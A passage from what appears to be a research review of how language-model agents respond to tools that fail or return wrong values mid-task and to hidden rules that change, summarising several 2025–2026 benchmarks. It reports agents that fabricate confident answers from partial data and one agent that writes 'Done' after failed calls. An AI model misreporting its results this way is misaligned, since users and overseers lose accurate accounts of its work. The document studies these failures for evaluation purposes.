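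The vague alert needs its own control, because an agent told that something changed may start to find problems that don't exist. Sending the same alert in some runs where the tool still quotes dollars would show how often the agent converts prices that were already correct.

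## Tools that fail or return wrong values partway through

Tools are the easiest part of an agent's environment to change during a task. Every request and result passes through software that the evaluator controls, so the evaluator can corrupt either one without changing the model or the tool. In experiments by several groups in 2026, agents coped far better with tools that returned an error than with tools that returned a wrong value without any warning.

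### How an evaluator breaks a tool

A *fault-injection layer* is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It receives requests as if it were the tool and passes them on as if it were the agent, so neither side needs modifying. The layer that Iannillo and colleagues built handles each call in four stages. In the Lisbon task, they would go like this:

1. The agent asks for hotel prices, and the layer reads the tool's name and the arguments.
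2. The layer checks its schedule, which says that every lookup after the first should come back in pounds.
3. It forwards the request to the real tool, receives 520, 455 and 390, divides each by 1.3, and gives the agent 400, 350 and 300.
4. It logs the fault, so that the evaluator can later confirm that the agent encountered it.

For an explicit fault, the layer can return an error without calling the real tool. If the tool changes something, it matters whether the real operation ran. When the layer blocks a hotel booking and reports a timeout, no booking exists and the agent should try again, but if the layer lets the booking through and then reports a timeout, trying again books a second room. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults both before and after the real operation in a working installation of GitLab, a program for managing code, and then checked which files and records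 existed.

Iannillo and colleagues draw faults from a random sequence that they can replay, but the draws also depend on which calls the agent makes, so two agents can get different faults on the same task. Zhu and colleagues instead fix the false response for each task in advance, so every model gets the same one.

The layer itself could also disturb the agent, for instance by slowing it down. To check, Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the layer, with the layer passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. Agents finished 93 to 100 percent of runs without the layer and 95 to 100 percent when it passed everything through, so the layer itself did no visible harm.

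### Four faults and six models

Kraishan took 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a set of simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel sites and similar services. The six models tested were ordinary and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model tried every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. The two Claude models then repeated all their runs with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920.

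In the three explicit faults, the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call as if one of its parameters had been renamed. In the fourth, silent fault, the tool returned a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent, a list with an item missing, or a wrong value in one field. The layer altered only what the agent saw and left the simulated service in its correct state.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
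|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silently altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3 percent of explicit faults overall. They noticed the three kinds almost equally often, even though the kinds call for quite different responses, so they were probably reacting to the error message itself.

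With a false-alarm rate of 26.8 percent, the sensitivity index d′ is 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98 for explicit faults and 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84 for silent ones. These values are rough because the false alarms were measured at a different point in the run. Kraishan's judge looked at the midpoint of fault-free runs, but half of the timeouts and altered values had occurred by the second step. By the midpoint, an agent has had more time to run into ordinary problems that it might mention. If the false-alarm rate at the second step were 10 percent, the two values would be 2.64 and 1.50, but they would still differ by 1.14 because both use the same false-alarm rate. The evidence that agents miss silent faults more often is therefore much firmer than either value of d′.

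Because so many faults came early, the agent may have had no evidence that some of the values were altered. The 41 percent that agents missed therefore probably overstates their carelessness, though Kraishan doesn't say how many alterations left no evidence.

### When two normal runs disagree

A run counted as recovered only if its final state exactly matched that of a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, ranging from 84.4 percent for the ordinary Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7 percent for three of the other models. Timeouts left the match rate 40 points below a perfect score but less than 4 points below the fault-free rate, a difference that could easily be chance.

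Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, and the agents may not have been responsible for the whole drop. Kraishan writes that calls made after a fault behaved normally, but also that no retry could restore a lost tool. If the tool never came back, some tasks may have become impossible, and an agent that correctly said so would still have counted as a failure.

Silently altered values, which agents noticed least, hardly affected the final state, which is why noticing and recovering looked unrelated in Kraishan's pooled results.

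After a fault, agents rarely got stuck repeating an identical call. They called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of runs, but with identical arguments in less than 2 percent. Many runs ended early because the harness allowed only 15 tool calls. Even without a fault, 23.2 percent of runs reached that limit.

The finding that reasoning models notice less and replan more comes mainly from Qwen3. Its reasoning version noticed faults 16.6 percentage points less often than its non-reasoning version and changed its next action 17.8 points more often. Claude and DeepSeek showed smaller differences in the same direction, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. All six models are now well behind the best available.

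### Tasks with known detours

Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, so that researchers could know which ways around a fault exist and judge whether an agent found a good one. Each task starts as a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which results feed into which later calls. A language model then writes the user's request, and the task is accepted only if a second model can reconstruct the graph from the request alone.

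The graphs come in four levels. At the first level, each graph is a single chain of about five calls. At the second, one step has a substitute. At the third, a whole sequence of tools can replace another. The fourth combines several such choices in tasks of about eleven calls. Zhu and colleagues list every valid route through each graph.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. The silent faults are usually obvious, such as a tool result that contradicts itself, breaks the laws of physics, lacks a required field or answers a different question.

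Their measure of recovery is the *perturbation recovery rate*:

PRR = (runs in which the agent met the fault and responded correctly) / (runs in which the agent met the fault)

The correct response is to retry after a transient fault and to use a workaround for a permanent one, or to explain that the task is impossible if no workaround exists. PRR is measured separately from final success, so an agent that responds well to the fault but later fails for another reason still gets credit.

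*Recovery cost* measures wasted calls. Let c be the number of calls the agent makes from the first faulty response to the end, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. Then

cost of a run = 1 − s × c* / max(c, c*)

where s is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If four calls would have been enough and the agent succeeds with eight, the cost is 0.5. If the agent fails, it is 1. When Zhu and colleagues average these costs, they divide by all runs and count those in which the agent never met the fault as zero. If 80 of 100 runs meet the fault at an average cost of 0.5, the reported figure is therefore 0.40. An agent that avoids the faulty tool can look efficient without ever having recovered from anything.

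The evaluation covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a prompt that warned them about faults, their average PRR was 81.4 percent for explicit transient faults and 27.7 percent for silent transient ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38.1 and 17.6 percent. Averaged across transient and permanent faults, PRR was 37 percentage points lower when the faults were silent, a relative drop of more than 60 percent. The gap was smaller for permanent faults only because agents already did badly when those were explicit.

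Resilience to faults did not seem to increase with model size as quickly as skill did. Across six models with downloadable weights, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher on fault-free tasks but a PRR only 4.9 points higher. The six models come from different developers and differ in much more than size, so the exact ratio means little. But Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of the same model and found that gpt-oss-120B kept no larger a share of its fault-free score under faults than gpt-oss-20B did.

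### Confident answers from half the data

When an agent doesn't recover from a fault, it can report the failure or make up an answer. Kaynar and colleagues distinguish the two in RetryRealistic, a benchmark of 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. The benchmark uses real files, databases and permissions, so an agent denied access to a file gets the operating system's own error. They compared the final answer from each of 2,100 runs with the known correct answer.

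| Final answer | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Fabricated | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

A fabricated answer here is any wrong or unsupported result that the agent states as fact. Success rates alone would not show how DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed in this respect. The two recovered about equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabricated answers, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

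Agents fabricated results most often when a tool returned only part of its data, doing so in 38.3 percent of those runs. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system refused access outright, agents usually said they couldn't get the data.

These two faults differ in several ways, so Kaynar and colleagues also damaged the same call in the same tasks and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after partial data, 19.8 percent after an empty result and 16.0 percent after a refusal. In 91 percent of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled results, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning the agent accepts bad data at first sight and builds on it.

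Agents accept wrong tool results even when they could have worked out the answer themselves. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) covers several model families, including Gemini and Muse. Models that answered 85 to 94 percent of questions correctly without tools still adopted a corrupted tool result on 49 to 60 percent of the questions they could otherwise answer. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), plausible false results lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy on mathematics problems from 100 to 72.4 percent and Claude Sonnet's from 100 to 81.5 percent, though each model was tested on fewer than 30 corrupted problems.

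Reasoning reduced fabrications in RetryRealistic. When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without writing out their thoughts, correct answers stayed at about 45 percent but fabrications rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. This seems to contradict Kraishan, whose reasoning models noticed less. But Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning and graded their answers, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and relied on what they wrote after a fault. A reasoning model may suspect a fault without mentioning it in that text. Kaynar and colleagues have better evidence on the narrower question of whether thinking first makes an agent less likely to repeat bad data.

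The low scores in RetryRealistic partly reflect its rules. Agents recovered in only 6.6 percent of runs when they lacked permission to read a file, but the harness also stopped them from changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's recovery rate on those tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. Many users, though, would rather an agent asked before granting itself access. Many of these faults are also not strictly mid-episode changes, because the tool or file was already broken when the agent first tried it.

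### Why one prompt worked and another did not

Kraishan added a line instructing the two Claude models to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every tool call. This had no measurable effect. The share of silent faults they detected went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent, and recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

The warning prompt in ToolMaze had a large effect on some models. The table shows success rates with silent faults.

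| Model | No fault | Transient, standard prompt | Transient, warning | Permanent, standard prompt | Permanent, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.00% | 25.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% | 8.50% | 17.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% | 7.25% | 9.00% |

The wording of the two prompts explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also ask the agent to check results, but they give it a good deal more to go on:

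| Does the prompt... | Kraishan's line | ToolMaze warning |
|---|---|---|
| ask the agent to check results? | Yes | Yes |
| warn that tools may fail or return odd data? | No | Yes |
| describe a bad result? | No | Yes (missing fields, unreasonable values, wrong types) |
| mention other ways to do a step? | No | Yes |
| say when to stop and report? | No | Yes |

The ToolMaze warning includes a sample message for an agent that has to stop, about a pricing tool that "returned corrupted data after retry". An agent reading it learns that data may be corrupt and that it should retry before giving up. Retrying is the right response to a transient fault, and stopping doesn't count as success when a retry would work, so permission to stop can't explain Gemini's gain on those faults.

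The prompts also differ in how well they match the faults. The ToolMaze warning describes nearly the same defects that the benchmark injects, so an agent that follows it checks for the right problems. But a number that is off by 30 percent has no missing fields and is often plausible. Kraishan's agents were also told, with or without the extra line, to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly.

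In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, while the catalogue silently mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. The harness, the software around the agent, can detect this with extra queries. Suppose the catalogue holds 120 records from 2020 and an agent asks how many of them are in English. If the language filter does nothing, the catalogue returns 120 for English and 120 for not English, when the two counts should add up to 120.

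| What seven open models received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.0% |
| A caution, with permission to say that the count can't be determined | 73.3% |
| A warning that this result failed a check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No result, because the harness withheld it | 1.7% |

The evidence and the permission each had little effect alone, but together they cut wrong answers by about three-quarters. Wrong-answer rates for individual models still ranged from 0 to 59 percent. Agents often understood the warning and gave the bad number anyway, so an added line asking for another check wouldn't fix the problem. Three GPT-5.6 models also gave wrong answers in 70.2 percent of runs without protection, so the weakness is not limited to old or small models. The drawback of the protection is that an agent whose result has been withheld usually reports that it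 can't answer instead of finding the right count.

Agents also benefit from being told about alternative tools. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) included the ToolMaze warning from the start, yet four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed only 10.9 percent of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. This rose to 28.1 percent when each suspicious result came with a notice that described what looked wrong and listed tools that could do the same job. In a separate test, a notice without the list worked no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.

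Kaynar and colleagues found the same limit when they prompted agents never to invent data. The prompt reduced fabrication after explicit errors, but after partial data the fabrication rate went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that treats the rows it received as complete doesn't recognize that it is inventing data.

Kraishan's result therefore shows that a bare request to check has little effect, but other prompts could still help. The difference in wording may explain why the two prompts produced different results, though this is an inference because nobody has run both on the same tasks and models. Adding the ToolMaze sentences one at a time to Kraishan's tasks would test it. The test should also include runs without a fault. Zhu and colleagues used only the standard prompt in their fault-free runs, so it is unknown how often their warning makes an agent distrust a tool that works.

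### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message can determine what an agent does. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same error text but varied how it reached them.

An agent normally receives an error as the result of the failed call. After a temporary error, when the correct response was to repeat the call, five of the first six models did so in at most 37 percent of cases. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly. Someone using a benchmark that returns errors the normal way could easily conclude that these models don't know when to retry.

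Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models, which then rarely stopped when an error was permanent. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 percent of cases with the normal form, but in only 2 percent when the failed call was deleted and advice to stop was added to the user's message. It stopped in 100 percent of cases when the failed call was kept and the same advice came after it in a new message. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 attempts with the failed call deleted, even when the message ordered it not to call any more tools.

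Woo and colleagues then built the safer form into the software that runs the model and tested it on existing benchmarks. Success on ToolMaze's explicit faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, where a timeout or a renamed parameter had lowered agents' scores by only about 4 points, leaving little to recover. The missing tool lowered scores more, but the software classed that error as ambiguous and gave no advice about it.

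Advice can also make an agent less likely to complete a task. In Gupta's GitLab tests, an agent that tried to finish too early got either a neutral request to take one more turn or a list of unfinished steps with advice. GPT-4o mini completed 65.7 percent of tasks with the neutral message and 57.4 percent with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral message led to success, the obstacle was a rate limit that would have cleared within five seconds. The advised agents made no further calls and reported that they couldn't finish.

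The advice ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. Gupta can't tell whether that sentence or another part of the message caused the harm, but the sentence resembles the permission to stop that helped a lot in the catalogue experiment. Such permission is useful when the data are permanently wrong but harmful when the agent only has to wait. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did 7.9 points worse with advice in one experiment, though in later tests with revised advice it completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed, with or without the advice.

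Two benchmarks can measure different recovery rates for the same model and the same tool fault because their harnesses present the error differently. Evaluators should publish the error message exactly as the agent received it and state where it appeared in the conversation.

### Tools that fail at random

Some benchmarks use tools that are unreliable from beginning to end. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,040 generated tasks with 30 simulated tools. Each tool has a base success rate of 80 percent and otherwise returns a failure such as a timeout or an invalid input. This rate stays constant, so the agent has no mid-episode change to notice.

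The agent has ten turns. Suppose it makes one call per turn, each call succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the task needs five successful calls. An agent that never retried would finish 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Retrying every failure would raise that to 99.4 percent, so random failures alone would rarely stop a persistent agent on a task of that length.

Seven models averaged 51.4 percent with only the basic instructions, ranging from 47.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 54.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Ao and colleagues added a plan calculated to maximise the chance of success when tools fail at random, the average rose to 62.1 percent. When they instead asked the models to reason step by step, the average was 50.8 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing the right tools and order, which would be a problem even if every call worked.

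Ao and colleagues also damaged some of the plans by removing steps or putting them in the wrong order. GPT-4o mini's score dropped only from 67.7 to 62.2 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 60.1 to 20.0 percent, far below its score with no plan. If an agent follows instructions too closely, a flawed plan can lower its score more than a faulty tool does.

When failures are random, an evaluator also needs to distinguish a run of bad luck from a tool that has stopped working. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes both cases and limits the random failures. An ordinary tool responds properly to 60 percent of calls and never has more than two random failures in a row, while a blocked tool fails every time. A third failure in a row therefore always means that the tool is blocked and that switching to another is the right decision. Without the limit, a working tool would fail three times in a row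 in 6.4 percent of attempts, and an agent that gave up on it would unfairly look hasty.

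## Hidden rules that change during play or tool use

An agent can compare a broken tool's output with the tool's description, but a hidden rule has no description, so the agent has to infer it from feedback on its choices. When the rule changes, the only sign is that choices that used to be right are now wrong. Card sorting is the oldest test of this kind. Several groups have given it to language models, and their results seem to contradict each other.

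### Sorting cards by an unknown rule

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) used a 64-card version in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. On each trial, the model sees four key cards, such as one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, and has to match a new card to one of them. If the new card has two yellow circles, it matches the yellow crosses by colour, the green stars by number and the blue circles by shape. As in the standard test for people, the model is told only whether its choice was right, and the rule changes without notice after ten right answers in a row.

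If the rule has just changed from colour to shape, picking the yellow crosses is a perseverative error, while picking the green stars is an ordinary one.

Since players aren't told when the rule changes, even a perfect player makes about one perseverative error per change. A very low count can also be a sign of poor play. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged only 1.7 perseverative errors per session when it had to answer straight from pictures of the cards, because it hardly ever learned a rule that it could then keep using after the change.

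### Why the studies disagree

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models did far worse than people at sorting cards by a hidden rule that changed every 10 to 15 cards. They described 102 cards in text to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The models sorted 27 to 44 percent of cards correctly, while people in earlier studies managed 70 to 80 percent. A program that always sorted by colour would have scored about 33 percent, since each rule applied about a third of the time. The models made no fewer perseverative errors (sorting by the old rule) after a new rule had been in force for a while, and their accuracy fell as the session went on.

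Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with either pictures or text, and asked for either an immediate answer or written reasoning first. The table shows the average number of rules each model completed per session, over ten sessions. Thirty people who took the same test completed an average of 4.7.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
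| Pictures, immediate answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text, immediate answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pictures, written reasoning | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Text, written reasoning | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. De Langis and colleagues had their models answer without written reasoning, because the human versions ask people to respond quickly. The models in the other study completed less than one rule per session under the same restriction. When they could reason in writing and received the task as text, they did about as well as people. Under those conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors per session over five rule changes, which is close to the minimum.

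Small details of the set-up also mattered. GPT-4o almost always counted the five cards in a picture as six. When Hao and colleagues removed the statement that the rule would never combine features, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 0.3 fewer. Gemini's drop may have had little to do with flexibility, since it had many more possible rules to consider without that statement.

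*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses finer measures than accuracy and the number of completed rules, neither of which shows where a model went wrong. The hidden rule changes after five correct answers in a row. A model that needs *g* cards to complete a rule scores 5/*g* for it, so a model that makes two mistakes and then gets five cards right scores 5/7, or 0.71. A rule that the model never completes scores zero.

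A second measure, *perseverative responses*, counts choices that follow any rule the feedback has already excluded since the last change. It omits the unavoidable first error, because the model has not yet had feedback under the new rule. A third measure, *failure to maintain set*, is the error rate after the model has made three correct choices in a row and so presumably knows the rule.

When eleven people could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models could, they averaged 0.84 on the speed score, or roughly one wasted card per rule. The test covered ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best matched or beat the people when given text. When given pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to one that had already failed. Someone looking only at accuracy could easily conclude that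 these models were slow to find new rules.

### Does the model already expect the rule to change?

The test has been famous for decades, so a model may know from its training that the rule changes after a run of right answers. Such a model needs less evidence to abandon a rule, and its score is a weaker measure of how it would handle a change it didn't expect.

Hao and colleagues checked for memorization with a disguised version, in which the model sorts alien star systems by the shape of their orbits, the gas in their atmospheres and the number of moons. The results followed the same pattern as with cards, so the models weren't simply recalling the original materials. But the disguised version kept the test's structure, including the rule change after ten right answers, so a capable model might still recognize the test.

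De Langis and colleagues told their models in the instructions that the rule would change, and the models still failed to adapt, so expecting a change is not enough by itself. To check whether the stronger models rely on their knowledge of the test, an evaluator could run sessions in which the rule never changes and count how often a model abandons a rule that still works. A model that relies on this knowledge should abandon the rule more often around the tenth right answer than elsewhere.

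### Three groups of calendar tools

Ye disguises a task with the structure of card sorting as office work. The agent handles 90 requests in a row, such as finding 75 minutes for two colleagues on Tuesday morning and drafting an email that proposes a time. It has three groups of five calendar tools, and the groups differ only in their tools' names and descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and calling a tool from either of the others returns a failure message that gives no reason.

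The agent isn't told about the shift, but it can see the failures that follow. A group either always works or always fails, so a single failure shows that the group is no longer reliable. Retrying won't help, as it might with a one-off tool fault, and the agent has to remember for the next 25 requests that the group fails.

| Requests | Group that works |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | A |
| 16–40 | B |
| 41–65 | A (reversal), B (no change) or C (novel target) |
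| 66–90 (only in the branches that shifted to A or C) | A, B or C |

After request 40, Ye saves the session and continues it three times, once with each group working. The branches that shifted to A or C split into three again after request 65, while the unchanged branch stops there. Ye measures results at nine points, three at request 65 and six at request 90. The branches share the same history up to the split, so a difference between them comes from the shift and not from what the agent did earlier. Ye ran each of the four main models through 16 such trees.

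The *target share*, *s*, is the fraction of the agent's calls to the three groups that go to the one that works. Ye calculates it separately for each stretch after a scheduled switch point, including the branches where nothing changes. *Set-shifting accuracy* is the product of these shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends half its calls to the right group in every stretch has a Φ of 0.5 after the first stretch, 0.25 after the second and 0.125 after the third. Φ falls with each stretch unless the agent is perfect, so evaluators can only compare agents' Φ at the same point in the schedule. For example, MiMo-V2.5's Φ fell from 0.31 after a reversal to A to 0.25 after 25 more requests with A still working, although its target share barely changed (0.82, then 0.83).

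Ye also records the completion rate. A request counts as complete if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the supporting tools the request needs, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the email. The table gives the target share and the completion rate for requests 41 to 65.

| Model | Back to A | Still B | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 100% | 0.52, 98% | 0.25, 87% |
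| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.53, 75% | 0.86, 94% | 0.40, 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74, 74% | 0.70, 80% | 0.23, 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.82, 99% | 0.40, 100% | 0.17, 60% |

Compared with no change, the shift to a new group lowered the completion rate by 11 points for GPT-5.5 and by 28 to 41 points for the other models.

### Succeeding by trying everything

GPT-5.5 completed 87 percent of requests after the shift to C, even though only a quarter of its calls went to C. It did this by calling several groups for the same request, and it called all three in 51 percent of requests.

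An agent that calls every group every time will complete its requests whichever group works, without having to notice a change, so its completion rate can't show whether it did. If it calls each group once each time, its target share is always 0.33 and its Φ after three stretches is 0.04. GPT-5.5's Φ on the paths that included C before request 65 was 0.06 or 0.07.

In the branch without a change, GPT-5.5's target share was also only 0.52, long after B had started working. It was hedging even though nothing new had gone wrong, so a low target share alone is not evidence that it missed a change.

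GPT-5.5 may still have responded to each failure. It called the same set of groups throughout a stretch in only 9 percent of cases, so it wasn't following a fixed routine. It could have tried an old group, switched when that failed, then started with the old group again at the next request. The order of its calls would help show whether it did this, because an agent that has learned from the shift should try C first rather than only after A and B have failed.

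Hedging is a reasonable strategy when extra calls do little harm, and engineers deliberately use redundant requests for the same reason. Looking up a meeting time with three calendars wastes a few seconds, but booking the Belém in Lisbon through three tools could leave the user with three rooms. Hedging also works only if failures are visible, because an agent that receives three different plausible prices still has to work out which is right.

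### Agents that stay with a dead tool

DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group and stay with it, whether that helped or hurt. In one run it chose group A at the start and ignored both later shifts. At request 41, the user asked for a morning meeting. The agent tried two calendar tools, noted "All failed", took an afternoon slot from the time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and wrote "Done". It never checked whether another group might work, and it handled the next 24 requests the same way.

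MiMo-V2.5 completed 99 percent of requests after the return to A, but it had never stopped calling A. When B kept working, its target share was only 0.40, and it completed those requests because it was calling both groups. Because the return to A matched the agent's old habit, an evaluator who tested only reversals would have credited it with adapting.

For this reason, Ye counts a return to the previous group as classic perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group, meaning that at least 80 percent of its calls in requests 36 to 40 went to B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met this criterion in 12 of 16 trees and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. When these settled agents missed C, DeepSeek went back to B in 100 percent of cases and Gemini in 93 percent, much as people do when they keep sorting by the old rule. GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 each met the criterion in only two trees. MiMo had trouble learning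 which group worked in the first place.

Two smaller experiments suggest that these patterns depend more on the model than on the set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5 and GPT-5.5 showed the same patterns in a second harness, with four runs per model. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 hedged like GPT-5.5 after the shift to C, with a target share of 0.34 and 99 percent of requests completed. After a reversal, however, it committed to A, with a share of 0.97.

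The models probably didn't treat the job as a test, although the evidence is limited. Ye searched the written reasoning of two of them for references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5.

### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added a few sentences to the prompt. They told the agent to keep using whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to switch to a different group as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in the same turn. Set-shifting accuracy, averaged over the nine endings, changed as follows:

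| Model | Standard prompt | Adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Most of GPT-5.5's sixfold gain probably reflects the instruction not to mix groups, which had kept its target share low, rather than a reduction in rigidity. Its average completion rate over the nine endings was already about 92 percent, so the prompt could have raised that rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The user mainly benefits from fewer wasted calls.

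The adaptive prompt helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more. After shifts to C, the model omitted the working group in 36 percent of requests with the standard prompt and in none with the adaptive prompt. In one run with the adaptive prompt, it tried B, then A, then C at request 41, and used only C from then on. It evidently could adapt but didn't do so without being told to. The other two models barely improved, and MiMo-V2.5 missed C slightly more often than with the standard prompt.

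The prompt is roughly the opposite of the disclosed condition that Singh and colleagues used, because it tells the agent how to respond to a change without saying what has changed. If the prompt improves performance, that suggests the agent could see the failures but lacked a policy for acting on them.

More informative error messages made little difference. Ye replaced the bare failure message with one saying the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's Φ on one path went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 0.36 with one message and 0.34 with the other. These comparisons rest on only four or five runs with the new message, and the word "temporarily" might have encouraged the agents to try again later.

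The descriptions of the tools had a larger effect. In two other jobs, handling software incidents and managing cloud storage, Ye described the same groups of tools either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. Agents called fewer groups when they were described as rivals in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. GPT-5.5 called about one storage group per request instead of all five. Much of what looks like an agent's caution may therefore come from how its tools are described. Calling fewer groups helped only when the agent picked the right one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually settled on a wrong one.

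### A business rule that drifts

In Ye's test, the agent has to find the one group out of three that works. *AdaExploreBench* is harder because its hidden rules combine several quantities and the agent has to design its own experiments to discover them.

In one episode, the agent is a planning supervisor at a factory. For each work order it can keep the current sequence, rearrange it, authorize overtime or move the order to another line. It sees eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour, but only three affect which action is best. The rule may add up the three quantities, require all of several conditions, require any one of them, or check them in a fixed order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies.

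Each episode has twelve batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how well each of the four actions would do on them. The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. Each time, a new quantity replaces one of the three relevant ones, and another of the three starts to have the opposite effect.

The main score, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. If the best action always earns 1 and the worst 0, then

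calibrated accuracy = (agent's average − random choice's average) / (1 − random choice's average)

An agent that earns 0.8 where random choice earns 0.5 scores 0.6, or 60 percent.

Six of the eight models scored clearly above chance before the change, and these six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. An agent could in principle avoid this loss by repeating a few old test cases before answering and noticing that the results differ. In card sorting, by contrast, an agent can learn that the rule has changed only from its first error.

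None of the six agents fully recovered. Over the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change. They had five to seven batches on either side of the change, so lack of time doesn't explain this. The new rule could be harder to learn than the old one, or their memory of the old one could have misled the agents.

The benchmark also has three comparison conditions. In the stationary condition, the rule never changes. In the evidence-given condition, the agent can still see its past cases. In the forced-probe condition, the agent must run a minimum number of test cases before every batch. The table gives calibrated accuracy in percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best model in the default condition, at 67.3 percent, but had no runs in the other three.

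| Model | Default | Stationary | Evidence given | Forced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
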